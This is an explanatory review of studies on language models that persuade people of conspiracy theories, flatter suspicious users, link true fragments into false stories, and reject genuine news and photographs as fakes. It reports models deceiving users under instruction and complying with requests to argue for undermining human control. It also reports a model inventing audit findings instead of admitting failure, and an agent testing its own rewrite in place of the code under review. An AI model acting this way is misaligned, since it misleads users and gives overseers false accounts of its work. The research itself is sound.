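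In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The share of false claims in its bunking fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, and bunking raised belief by 4.6 points instead of 11.9. One reason for the smaller rise was that the model didn't argue for the theory in about 15% of the bunking conversations. In those conversations, it often started to present accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points. Under the same instruction, debunking still lowered belief by 11.0 points.

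When the truthful model did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% as large as the ordinary model's. Costello and colleagues compare this to *paltering*, which means misleading people with true statements. A model can do this by picking out suggestive facts and leaving out their context, much as an anomaly hunter does when he points out that a man held an open umbrella near Kennedy's car on a sunny day. Checking each claim for accuracy won't catch this, because the error lies in what the reader concludes from the claims together.

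The conversations had a less worrying effect on what people said they would share. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote imaginary social media posts before and after the conversation. After debunking, the share who would publish a post supporting the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points. After bunking, the largest increase for any model was 8.8 points, which could be due to chance. People seem to have been more cautious about what they would say publicly than about what they believed.

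### Which models agree to do it

The fourth experiment also compared models from four companies, with their normal safeguards in place and permission to invent evidence.

| Model instructed to argue for the theory | Conversations in which it tried | False claims among those supporting its side | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 points |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
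| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 usually ignored the instruction and argued against the theory, so belief fell. This shows that a capable model can resist such requests, but most of these models didn't. Claude Opus 4.6 had at least as much effect as Gemini and Grok, though the share of its claims that were false was only about half as large. This also suggests that persuading people of a conspiracy theory doesn't require constant lying.

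A model's willingness to persuade can change from one release to the next, so a result for one release is a poor guide to its successor. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, February 2026) reported that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused 15–20% of requests to argue for conspiracy theories or for undermining human control, whereas earlier models had refused almost none. Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly all of them. GPT-5.2 then resisted far more often than GPT-5.1 had, while Claude Opus 4.6 complied more often than Opus 4.5. The two teams used different instructions, which may explain part of these differences.

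Most people who bring a suspicion to a chatbot don't tell it to deceive them, so a likelier problem is *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with its user. These experiments can't show how often that happens, because the researchers told the model which side to take, but they do show the effects that agreement can have. The bunking model received the person's own half-formed suspicion as its first message and built a case for it. In the first experiment, people rated it 6.15 out of 10 for telling them things they hadn't heard before, compared with 5.14 for the debunking model. They also rated its arguments as stronger and its manner as more collaborative, but didn't rate it as more biased, and their trust in AI rose more. A company that judged its chatbot by such ratings would have a reason to prefer the version that agreed.

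People may also think a chatbot agrees with them when it doesn't. In *Just the Facts*, some participants whose belief hadn't fallen said this was because they and the model already agreed, although it had argued against them.

### Two replies to a suspicious user

An invented example shows how a chatbot might strengthen or weaken anomaly hunting without saying anything false. A fire destroys an English town's archive on a summer night, and a user suspects that the council started it to get rid of embarrassing records. The user lists three odd details. The camera at the loading bay wasn't recording. The council's first statement said the fire began at 21:40, but the first emergency call came at 22:40. A clerk carried out a box of files that afternoon.

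In a poor reply, the chatbot calls these excellent questions and adds, correctly, that the council had changed sprinkler maintenance companies two months earlier. The user now has four odd-looking details, still doesn't know whether any of them is unusual, and seems to have the support of a well-informed source.

In a good reply, the chatbot starts with the detail it can explain. The fire service's published log uses universal time, which is an hour behind British summer time. The council copied 21:40 from the log without converting it, so the fire and the call happened at about the same time.

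The chatbot acknowledges that nobody has explained why the camera was off, then asks how often that camera fails. If maintenance records show that it was off on 60 of the previous 200 nights, there was about a 30% chance that it would be off on the night of an accidental fire. Even if an arsonist would certainly have switched it off, that is only about 3.3 times as likely (the likelihood ratio). If the camera had worked on all 200 nights, the failure would be much stronger evidence of arson, and the chatbot should say that too.

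The same question applies to the box, because clerks may carry out several every day. The archive's register should show what was in this one and whether anyone returned it. The chatbot could also ask how many other details the user looked at before finding these three.

The experiments support only part of this advice. The comparison with the No Facts version suggests that it helps to explain what one can. After the Trump shooting, the model often admitted what was unknown, but nobody measured the effect of those admissions separately. None of the experiments tested whether it helps to ask how common a detail is.

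### Changing a belief and changing a habit

None of these studies shows that people change the way they draw conclusions from odd details. The nearest evidence comes from participants' beliefs about another event. Two months after the first Trump shooting, a gunman hid on Trump's property, and prosecutors charged him with attempted assassination. Costello and colleagues surveyed 270 of the believers from their first experiment about the incident. The odds of saying that the truth about it would be hidden from most people were about half as high among those who had received the debunking dialogue as among the others.

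In the Kirk follow-up, however, 872 participants answered similar questions after an attack on a Latter-day Saints church in Michigan, and those who had received the dialogue were about as suspicious as the rest. The dialogue group's belief in other popular conspiracy theories was 3.3 points lower. After the researchers adjusted for which participants had returned, the difference was 2.3 points and could have been due to chance. The 2024 study had found a similar fall of about 2.5 points in a larger sample.

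Even a clear effect on other theories would not show that people were reasoning better. They might have become less suspicious in general, or remembered facts about the first Trump shooting that also seemed relevant to the second incident.

About 12 days after the first of the 2024 experiments, participants answered six questions about whether beliefs should change in response to evidence. These questions come closer than other measures to capturing anomaly hunting itself, though they covered attitudes and didn't test reasoning. Participants who had received the debunking dialogue scored almost exactly the same as the control group, so there is no sign that the conversation changed how they think about evidence.

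The content of the conversations may explain this. In *Just the Facts*, only about 3% of the models' claims were about how to weigh evidence, and belief didn't fall more in conversations with a larger share of them. Belief did fall more in conversations with more claims about what would follow if the theory were true, such as how many people would have had to keep the secret. But this is a correlation, which the researchers didn't test by varying the instructions.

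Some earlier attempts to reduce conspiracy belief without AI targeted how people think in general. *The efficacy of interventions in reducing belief in conspiracy theories* (O'Mahony, Brassil and colleagues, 2023) reviewed several experiments that prompted people to think analytically. These experiments also measured belief as the outcome, and the prompts lowered it only slightly.

A direct test would give people records of unfamiliar events, some genuine and some staged, and ask how likely each event was to have been staged. People who had learned to judge odd details better would become more accurate about both kinds, while people who had only become less suspicious would do better on the genuine events and worse on the staged ones.

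## Language models that see connections or faults that are not there

Language models make two errors that can contribute to anomaly hunting. They accept stories that true fragments suggest but do not establish, and when asked to look for faults, they report some that do not exist. Researchers have found high rates of both errors, mostly in older or smaller models, though newer models raise far fewer false alarms when they review code. The defining step of anomaly hunting is concluding that somebody staged or forged something, and a model can make either error without taking that step.

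### A false story made of true posts

Suppose one report says a police officer was present when an attack began, and a later report says he died. A reader may conclude that he was the first victim, although neither report gives the order of the deaths. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, call this *narrative overfitting*, which means accepting a story because it links true fragments, although the fragments do not establish the links.

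The researchers tested for it with 1,090 rumours, meaning false or unverified claims, that had spread on Twitter during six news events of 2014 and 2015, such as the attack on the French magazine *Charlie Hebdo* and the crash of a Germanwings airliner. For each rumour, they prepared a feed of factual posts that hinted at it without stating it as fact. A model first read the feed, summarised the events and stated its confidence. It then saw the rumour and judged whether the feed supported it, answering true or false. Each of 14 models did this five times per rumour.

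Twelve of the models accepted the rumour in more than 65% of runs. The average was 74.4% for proprietary models and 70.3% for models with downloadable weights. In 56 of the 84 combinations of a model and an event, at least half of all runs ended with the model accepting the rumour after stating a confidence of 80% or more. The stated confidence was in the model's own summary, not in the rumour.

These rates don't measure how often models go wrong with ordinary news, because the researchers chose and arranged the posts to mislead. The models also had to answer true or false, with no option to call the evidence inconclusive. Some of the inferences were fairly reasonable. In the Germanwings case, posts mentioned a lost radar signal and a time of 9:39 UTC, and a model concluded that the aircraft had vanished from radar at 9:39. Newer models may do better. Claude Haiku 4.5 from October 2025, the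 newest tested, had the lowest acceptance rate, 42.4%, while Claude 3 Haiku from March 2024 had the highest, 91.5%.

Adding a vote or a judge helped little. When five runs of a model voted, the majority accepted between 59.6% and 75.0% of the rumours, depending on the model family. A separate model that acted as judge, with access to the feed and all five reports, accepted between 57.7% and 69.5%. The same feed can mislead all five runs in the same way, so their agreement adds almost no evidence. Telling models to reason step by step raised acceptance by 3.1 and 6.8 points in the two small models that the researchers tried it on.

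The effect of each post also depended heavily on the others. For each of six models, Hu and colleagues identified the post that most increased the model's belief in the rumour when read alone. Deleting that post changed the model's verdict from true to false in 15.5% of feeds on average, compared with 4.8% for a random post. But adding the same post to ordinary reports about the event didn't consistently make the rumour more believable.

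### How a shift in coverage became a plot

One of the six events was the unrest in Ferguson, Missouri, after a police officer shot and killed Michael Brown, a Black teenager, in August 2014. The rumour was that the Ferguson police were leading a smear campaign against Brown. The feed's eight posts reported that the police had released surveillance footage, that people were discussing Brown's background, that the media's focus had shifted to his character, and that community members alleged bias. The model accepted the rumour because it saw the pattern as suggesting a "coordinated character attack". It stated 85% confidence, all five runs gave the same verdict, and the judge agreed.

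These posts don't show what the police intended, though the rumour may still have been true. Coverage might have turned to Brown's character because the police wanted it to, or because journalists had new footage and used it. Suppose such a shift would follow 90% of the time if the police were running a smear campaign, and 60% of the time if they had released the footage for some other reason. The likelihood ratio would then be only 1.5. The eight posts also aren't eight separate pieces of evidence, since the footage could have prompted the discussion of Brown's background, which could have prompted the complaints of bias. A memo telling officers to discredit Brown would be far stronger evidence.

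This example comes close to a conspiracy theory because it attributes a hidden plan to an authority, but it isn't anomaly hunting. The model accepted the story because the details fitted together, whereas an anomaly hunter starts from details that don't fit the official account. The model also didn't claim that anyone had faked the footage. Someone could easily combine the two errors by searching selectively for oddities and then joining them into a story with a culprit.

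### Checking for direct support

Hu and colleagues also built a check for whether each post alone, if accurate, would make the claim true. In their example, posts about delayed flights, crowded terminals and stranded passengers make it plausible that an airport has closed, but only something like an official closure notice establishes that it has.

A separate model sorts the posts into those that establish the claim, only suggest it, count against it or are irrelevant. The check raises an alarm if no post establishes the claim but enough favour it (in a feed of eight, two more than count against it). The judging model then receives a warning that no post establishes the claim and advice to answer "uncertain" if the posts only suggest it.

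The researchers tried this check with four models on 158 rumours and 80 true claims, all presented in similarly suggestive feeds. An answer counted as correct if the model accepted a true claim or did not accept a rumour. The check raised accuracy by 11.2 to 29.0 percentage points. When the researchers replaced the real names with fictional ones and rewrote the feeds, the gain was 5.6 to 13.7 percentage points.

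A model that accepted nothing would have been right in 158 of the 238 cases, or 66.4%. With the check, the four models scored between 68.3% and 76.8% on the feeds with fictional names, and lower on the originals. The check found direct support for only 38.8% of the true claims, so it could also flag most of the remaining true claims. It also can't recognise a conclusion that depends on several posts, such as an aircraft's rapid descent worked out from two altitude readings.

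In the comparison without the check, models couldn't answer "uncertain", so some of the gain may have come from that option alone. All four models were also small. The check therefore seems more useful for showing which evidence is missing than for deciding whether a claim is true.

### Ambiguous events

People also see connections that the evidence doesn't establish, but most models seem to do so more strongly. Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, gave nine models and about 100 people two stories about events that might be connected. One was about a surge in a coworker's emails and a promotion decision, and the other was about business owners' visits and price rises. Participants rated the connection from 1 to 7, where 4 meant "uncertain". People averaged 4.34 and the models 5.37. GPT-5.2, one of the newest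 models in the study, averaged 6.24. Step-by-step reasoning lowered the models' ratings, but they remained 11% above those of people.

The models did respond to evidence. In further tests of four models, average ratings fell to about 2.6 when the order of events counted against a connection, and rose to between 6.6 and 7.0 when records confirmed one. The models therefore overrated the connection mainly when the evidence was ambiguous.

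Mai and colleagues treat 4 as the correct answer for the ambiguous stories. This is debatable, because a suspicious coincidence can make a connection more likely than not without proving it, and people also gave ratings above 4. The comparison with people doesn't depend on that assumption, but it uses only two stories. *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (2025) found that three models made a related error by inferring causes in medical cases where the data showed no link. For example, 40% of patients might recover whether or not they took a pill.

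### Faults invented on request

A model can also report details that don't exist. In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues (2026) planted three errors in each of 150 academic papers on medicine and supply chains: a misspelling, a word that reversed a claim (such as "fragile" for "robust"), and an absurd phrase (such as "dolphin choir" for "supply chain"). They then asked Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro to find the errors in 60 of the papers.

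| Papers | Planted errors | Errors found |
|---|---|---|
| 2, one at a time | 6 | 3 (50%) |
| 10, in batches of 7 and 3 | 30 | 18 (60%) |
| 48, in six batches of 8 | 144 | 4 (2.8%) |

With the 48 papers, the model never reported that it could not do the job. It returned tables of errors with page numbers, supposed original wording and reasons. The errors included "telepathic squirrel", "quantum-powered toaster" and "flying pancake", none of which appeared in any of the papers. These phrases resemble the planted nonsense, so the model seems to have guessed what kind of error the researchers wanted.

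Parekh and colleagues attribute the collapse to batch size, but a difference of one paper is unlikely to have caused it. The model had found 15 of 21 errors in the batch of seven. It had to fetch every paper from a web address, and the researchers acknowledge that it may have failed to retrieve the later ones. They also tested only one model, once. Whatever the cause, the model invented findings when it should have reported a failure.

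Software can catch this kind of invention by searching the paper for the quoted phrase. A report about text that is in the paper is harder to judge. In one of the papers it read individually, the model listed six errors that nobody had planted, and the researchers didn't check whether they were real. Parekh and colleagues cite work by Lovering and colleagues in which most of the unplanted errors that models flagged turned out to be real. They also cite a test by Son and colleagues on 83 published papers with serious known errors, where at most 6.1% of any model's reports matched a known error.

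This reverses the order of reasoning in anomaly hunting. The people who built theories on the umbrella in Dallas started from a real detail and inferred a plot, whereas Gemini was told that the papers contained errors and made up the details. A request to find the signs of forgery in a photograph likewise assumes that there are some. *FramingQA* (2026) reports that, in tests covering law, medicine, finance and robotics, models reasoned from false assumptions built into the questions.

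### False alarms in code review

Code review offers a better measure of false alarms, because researchers can run a program to see whether it works. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models short programs, half labelled correct and half faulty, with a description of what each should do. In the simplest version of the task, the model only answered whether the program met the description. In the longest, it also had to explain any "no" and supply a corrected program. GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of one set of correct programs in the simplest version and 73.2% in the longest. Models most often claimed that the logic was wrong, frequently without giving an example of the error. In 14.1% of the explanations, they cited a requirement that wasn't in the description.

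*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) repeated the experiment with six newer models and found that many of the "correct" programs were faulty.

| Models and programs counted as correct | Rejected, verdict only | Rejected, with explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen's models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Farrag's models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
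| Farrag's models, after stricter tests | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Farrag's models, after checks of disputed programs | 3.7% | 5.9% |

After Farrag corrected the labels, asking for an explanation and a fix still raised the false alarm rate, but by only 2.2 points. The values in the last row may be slightly too low, because the checks concentrated on programs that a model had rejected. One round of checks found 39 more faulty programs, and a model had already identified the fault in 29 of them, so dismissing the models' complaints as false alarms would have missed real defects.

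Larger models also did better. With the longest request and before the final checks, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8% of the programs labelled correct, while the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 18.6%.

Even a low rate of false alarms can matter when faults are rare. If 10 programs in 100 were faulty, Farrag's final figures imply that a model asked for explanations and fixes would reject about 10 faulty programs and 5 correct ones, so a third of its rejections would be wrong. If 30 in 100 were faulty, about 12% of its rejections would be wrong.

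Farrag also tested a coding agent that ran on GPT-6.2 Astra and could execute programs. It ran commands in 171 of 300 reviews, but in 168 of those it replaced the program with its own corrected version and ran only that, which couldn't show that the original was broken.

Models can look for mistakes without raising many false alarms. *What Counts as a Mistake?* (2026) describes six runs of recent models that checked recitations of the Quran. The six runs raised only three false alarms in total on 233 units without a mistake. By contrast, *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2026) reports that older models called 0% to 47% of correct database queries defective, though each model saw only 15 such queries.

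A model that wrongly rejects a program has identified a programmer's mistake where there is none. This would be anomaly hunting only if the model also treated the supposed fault as a sign that someone had tampered with the code.

### Questionnaires on conspiratorial thinking

Corso, Pierri and De Francisci Morales (2025), in *Do Androids Dream of Unseen Puppeteers?*, looked for a general leaning towards such conclusions. They gave 126 statements from psychological questionnaires on conspiratorial thinking to four medium-sized models, including a version of Google's Gemma 3 without its safeguards. On a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement), the models averaged 3.8 for statements that the truth is hidden from the public, 3.4 for statements that there are no coincidences, and 2.2 for statements about UFOs.

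The researchers compared the models' answers to five of the statements with people's answers in an earlier survey by Bruder and colleagues. The largest difference was that the models agreed more than people did that seemingly unconnected events are often the result of secret activities (an average of 3.8 against 2.9). But people agreed more than the models did that secret organisations greatly influence politics (3.6 against 3.0).

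These scores are hard to interpret. The models were told to "predict an answer", without being told whose, so they may have been guessing what a typical respondent would say. Some of the statements, such as the one that politicians usually don't reveal their true motives, are also reasonable to agree with without believing in a conspiracy. The models also moderately agreed with control statements in favour of open-minded thinking, although people who favour such thinking tend to believe less in conspiracies. Part of the result may therefore come from a general tendency to agree, but the models' answers to a set of deliberately odd control questions were close to neutral.

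When Corso and colleagues added a list of conspiratorial beliefs to the instructions, the models' average agreement with conspiratorial statements rose above 4.5. This shows that the models readily adopt a view supplied by the user, but it doesn't show that they already held that view. The researchers are concerned that the safeguards did not prevent the models from adopting it.

A questionnaire can show differences between models given the same instructions, but it gives them no evidence to assess. A model could agree that nothing happens by coincidence and still judge a photograph correctly, or reject every conspiratorial statement and still call a true news report fake.

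## Language models that take true reports for fakes

On 17 November 2025, the day before Google released its model Gemini 3, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried it out and told it the year was 2025. The model, whose training data ended in 2024, answered that he was trying to trick it. He showed it news articles, images and search results from 2025. According to BusinessGhana, the model called them AI-generated fakes and described the "dead giveaways" in the images. Karpathy wrote that the model pointed to tiny details in the thumbnails of real search results and that it argued genuine Wikipedia entries were machine-made.

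He then realised he had forgotten to switch on the model's search tool. When he turned it on, the model looked up the news, found that his headlines were true and apologised, writing that its "internal clock was wrong".

This is a nearly complete example of anomaly hunting. The model started from the conclusion that it could not be 2025, found oddities in genuine documents, and treated each new piece of evidence as another forgery. It had some reason to trust the search tool more than Karpathy's screenshots, since a user can easily forge a screenshot. But it claimed to have found proof of forgery in the documents, when it could have said that it had no way to check them.

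Karpathy suspected that he had an early version with an out-of-date system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model), but the released version made similar mistakes. Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about AI, asked it to edit a piece of nonfiction and read the summary of its chain of thought that Google shows to users. As she reports in *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, the system prompt gave the correct date, 18 November 2025, but the model wrote that it must treat the newsletter as "a purely fictional scenario with 2025 as the date". It also assumed that GPT-5, which OpenAI had released that August, was made up.

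In February 2026 another user published excerpts in which Gemini 3 doubted the results of its own searches. Asked who led the US Department of War, it found news snippets dated 2026 and references to a second Trump term, and wrote that this "screams alternate reality or satire". When the user asked about the vice president hosting an episode of Charlie Kirk's show, it called the search results "almost certainly simulated" and suspected it was being tested. Asked about the most surprising events of 2026, it considered whether the system clock was wrong.

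The final answers were mostly fine. Blair got her edits, with no hint that the model took her newsletter for fiction, and the February user said that Gemini nearly always arrived at a reasonable answer. Treating a true report as a hypothetical does little harm when the task is to correct its grammar, but it matters more when someone asks whether the report is true.

### What a later date should tell a model

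Gemini 3 treated a date after its training data as a sign of fiction, although such dates are to be expected when a model is in use. *LLM knowledge cutoff dates* (2026) gives a cutoff of 1 December 2025 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out on 23 April 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has a cutoff in January 2026 and came out on 9 June. If people use such a model for a year after its release, every conversation takes place roughly four to seventeen months after the cutoff.

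Unfamiliar content is poor evidence of forgery. Suppose that, among articles dated a year after a model's training cutoff, 99% of genuine ones and all forged ones mention something the model has no record of, such as a new minister or product. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.01, so an unfamiliar detail barely raises the probability that an article is forged. In practice, an article with that date that contained nothing unfamiliar would be more suspicious.

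A model's own estimate of where its knowledge ends is also unreliable. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) compared how well models answered questions about dated facts with how often they claimed to know them. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B did no better than chance on facts from after the second quarter of 2021, but it claimed to know facts from as late as early 2023. GPT-5, by contrast, knew considerably more than it claimed to. If a model has no memory of an event, the event may have happened after the model's training cutoff, or it may have appeared too rarely in the training data.

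### Ignorance and disbelief

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later, an editor at *Wired* asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen." The version he used had a knowledge cutoff in September 2024, according to the *Columbia Journalism Review* article *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026). The search service Perplexity also denied the capture and said that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025". The AI critic Gary Marcus reports in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Anthropic's Claude and Google's chatbot answered correctly.

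This failure began as ignorance. Karpathy had shown Gemini genuine articles and the model rejected them, whereas ChatGPT had been given no report of the capture. Its training data could not have mentioned the event, so the lack of any mention was no evidence that it hadn't happened. But ChatGPT and Perplexity both went on to explain why the user might believe it had. ChatGPT suggested sensational headlines and misinformation on social media, and Perplexity suggested "misinformation or hypothetical scenarios". With no record of the event, both chatbots cast suspicion on reports they had not read.

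ChatGPT could have searched. When researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center asked it the same question on 5 January, it searched and answered correctly. CJR argues that OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the fault lay in inconsistent decisions about when to search. But Marcus found that the problem seemed fixed within a couple of hours, so OpenAI may have changed something before the Tow Center's test. A Perplexity spokesman gave a different explanation, saying that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so devoted less computing power to it.

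Some models are much more likely than others to decline a question they can't answer. *LLMLagBench* (2025) asked models about events after their knowledge cutoffs. Google's small Gemma 3 4B declined to answer 13% of the time, while its Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 99% of the time.

### True and false claims after the cutoff

Studies of fact-checking have produced conflicting results on whether models do worse on recent claims. In *RealFactBench* (2025), the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 70.1% on claims from before 2024 to 48.7% on the most recent ones. In *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025), GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 72.6% on claims from before its knowledge cutoff to 80.5% on later ones.

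Overall accuracy is a poor measure of this problem because it depends on how many of the claims are true. A model that called everything unfamiliar false would score 90% on new claims if nine in ten were false, but only 50% if half were. Fact-checkers mostly pick claims they suspect are false, so a model could do well on the claims they check while rejecting most true news.

A model can sometimes be right to reject a claim about an event that is not in its training data. For *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), researchers generated false claims about events after a model's cutoff and asked the model what it could base a verdict on. For 122 of the 240 false claims in the final set, the model's answer was general knowledge, which can refute a claim about the World Economic Forum implanting microchips, for example. For another 108, its answer was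 that it had no reliable basis.

Sun, Shang and colleagues measured the error more directly in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026). They collected 3,995 true claims that the models at first judged false, all about events of 2024 and 2025 too recent for the models to know about. They then gave the models correct evidence from the references in Wikipedia's current-events pages and asked again. In a separate test, they gave the models false evidence against correct verdicts on older claims.

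| Model | True new claims still rejected after correct evidence | Correct verdicts on older claims abandoned after false evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 75% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74% | 45% |
| Mistral-7B | 64% | 38% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 44% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 30% |
| Qwen3-32B | 11% | 49% |
| Llama3-8B | 3% | 69% |

Llama3-8B has a low figure in the first column, but the second column shows that it accepted almost anything. None of the seven models had low figures in both columns, as a good model would.

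Gemini 2.5 Flash, which almost always admitted ignorance in *LLMLagBench*, was among the models least likely to accept evidence, so admitting ignorance and accepting evidence seem to be separate abilities. When given correct evidence, it revised its answers on 52% of the older claims it had got wrong but only 26% of the new ones, as if being new counted against them. This fits what Karpathy saw in its successor. GPT-4o-mini showed the opposite pattern, accepting correct evidence for 27% of the older claims and 56% of the new ones.

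Sun and colleagues didn't record why models rejected the evidence. They allowed only two answers, so a model may have given the same answer whether it rejected the evidence as too thin or as fake. They also kept only claims that the models had first got wrong, so these figures don't show how often models reject true news in general.

### Genuine photographs

People also ask chatbots whether a picture is real. In June 2025 California governor Gavin Newsom shared a photograph of National Guard troops sleeping on a floor in Los Angeles. Some users accused him of spreading a fake image after ChatGPT described it as fake. The photograph was authentic, as the digital forensics expert Hany Farid told Michigan Public (2025). In March 2026 xAI's chatbot Grok repeatedly described a genuine photograph of a fire in Glasgow as AI-generated, according to Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow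 fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026).

The Tow Center gave seven chatbots ten real, widely published photographs by professional photojournalists. CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* reports that every chatbot called at least one of them AI-generated, and ChatGPT running OpenAI's o4-mini-high did so for six. Sometimes a chatbot called the downloaded file fake but a screenshot of the same photograph real.

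GPT-5 rejected a Reuters photograph of destruction in Gaza because it had not found the picture in the press, where it thought "such a striking scene" would probably have appeared. Failing to find a picture is good evidence that it's fake only if the search would probably have found a genuine one. Most of these chatbots searched for a description of the photograph instead of comparing images, and the description could fit thousands of other photographs. GPT-5 seemed to search by image only occasionally.

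Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) report a larger study of much newer models in *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*. They showed 66 real portraits and 132 AI-generated versions of the same faces, one at a time, to 19 models and compared the models' answers with those of 1,667 adults in an earlier study.

| Judge | Real photographs called AI-generated | AI-generated portraits called real |
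|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.2% | 3.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 22.7% | 0% |
| Adults | 14.3% | 15.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.5% | 12.9% |

Fable 5 distinguished real faces from generated ones better than people in their twenties did, but it called faces fake so readily that it rejected 15 of the 66 real photographs. That count may overstate the problem, because the models saw four labelled examples before the test, and Fable 5's overall score was higher with each of the five other sets of examples the researchers tried. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tended instead to call faces real, and rejected only one real photograph.

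Half of the images each adult saw were real, but real images will often make up a larger share in ordinary use. If 1 in 10 submitted pictures were AI-generated and Fable 5's error rates stayed the same, about two thirds of its accusations would be false. About one in seven of GPT-5.6 Sol's accusations would be false, but this estimate is very uncertain because it relies on a single false alarm.

Kim and colleagues also asked the models for reasons. When models cited overly smooth skin, their accuracy was 24 percentage points above average on generated portraits but 78 points below average on real ones. They tended to mention smoothness whenever they had decided that a picture was fake, whether or not it was. The skin in a real photograph may have looked smooth, but not because of AI. Still, "AI" verdicts that cited smoothness were right more often than those that didn't. The models never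 expressed uncertainty or said they had relied on intuition in any of their 3,738 explanations, whereas 49% of the adults said they had gone partly by feeling.

Specialised detectors make the same mistake. *FakeVLM-R1* (2026) describes an earlier detection model that mistook natural noise in authentic images for traces of synthesis. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested five leading detection tools. The tools called authentic images AI-generated 13% of the time, and the worst did so 40% of the time (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, 2026).

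Chatbots also miss fakes. In another NewsGuard test, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) showed three chatbots videos made with OpenAI's Sora, with the watermarks removed. Grok failed to identify them as AI-generated 95% of the time, ChatGPT 92.5% and Gemini 78%. A chatbot's verdict is therefore weak evidence that something is real or fake, unless someone has measured how often the chatbot flags real material and how often it misses fakes on similar material.

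### Improbable and impossible events

News often reports improbable events, so a model that confuses the improbable with the impossible will wrongly reject some of it. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can tell the two apart by comparing the probabilities that 35 models gave to pairs of sentences differing in one word. In one pair, the improbable sentence has an explorer giving a car a parking ticket, and the impossible sentence has the brake giving it the ticket.

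In the hardest pairs, the impossible sentence contained a word related to the topic, as "brake" is to cars, and the possible sentence did not. Every model performed at or below chance on these pairs. Larger models did no better, and in a family of models the researchers followed through training, accuracy never rose above chance. The models seem to have relied partly on which words usually occur together.

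In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) replied that models may represent the distinction internally even if their output probabilities don't show it. They fed a model pairs of sentences, one possible and one impossible, and recorded the numbers each sentence produced inside the network. They subtracted one set from the other and averaged the differences over many pairs, which gave a direction in the network's internal space. To classify a new pair, they checked which sentence lay further along that direction. In models with at least 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), this method matched or beat the output probabilities, including on the misleading pairs.

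This improvement came from better measurement rather than newer models. Lepori and colleagues tested models of up to 13 billion parameters, some from the same families as in the first study. Neither study tested the leading chatbots of 2026 or asked a model to judge a news report. Michaelov and colleagues looked at only one kind of impossibility, in which an object does something only a living being can do. Their result may help to explain why a model treats an unusual event as doubtful, but Gemini's mistake about the year was more basic, because it treated the passage of time, which was practically certain, as impossible.

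### A forged article from the future

All the reports and photographs so far have been genuine, so a model that believed everything would have judged them correctly. A forged article dated after the model's knowledge cutoff is harder to judge, if the model has no search tool. Suppose a user shows a model whose knowledge ends in December 2024 an article dated November 2025, which reports that a foreign army has captured a president. The user asks whether it is true.

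The date and the unfamiliar names don't help show whether the article is forged, since a genuine article would have them too, but the dramatic subject might. Suppose that 1 in 50 of the articles that users paste is forged, and that half of the forged ones report something equally dramatic, compared with 1 in 20 of the genuine ones. The dramatic subject raises the probability of forgery from 2% to about 17%, which is enough to recommend checking the report but far too low to call it fake. Nobody has measured these rates, so the true figure could be higher or lower. Genuine articles about dramatic events may be more common than they seem, since people ask about big news far more often than minor news.

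The model could reasonably answer that the article is more recent than its information, so it can neither confirm the event nor rule it out. It could add whether anything in the text conflicts with facts that are unlikely to have changed, such as the country's geography. It should suggest looking for the story on the publisher's website and in a second, independent outlet. If the user wants a summary, the model can write one and attribute the claims to the article. This answer is right whether or not the article is forged. The model could still reject some claims from general knowledge, such as that vaccines contain microchips, whatever the article's date.

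*LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) is the closest published test of this behaviour, with 4,392 claims about world news from November 2025. Models were given evidence from at least three days before each event, when "ambiguous" was the right answer for 84% of the claims. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, whose knowledge ended in August 2025, was right 80.7% of the time. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B scored 23.7% because it kept giving definite verdicts that the evidence didn't support. Only 47.6% of GPT-5.2's answers matched what later turned out to be true, so scoring only against the final truth would have penalised its caution.

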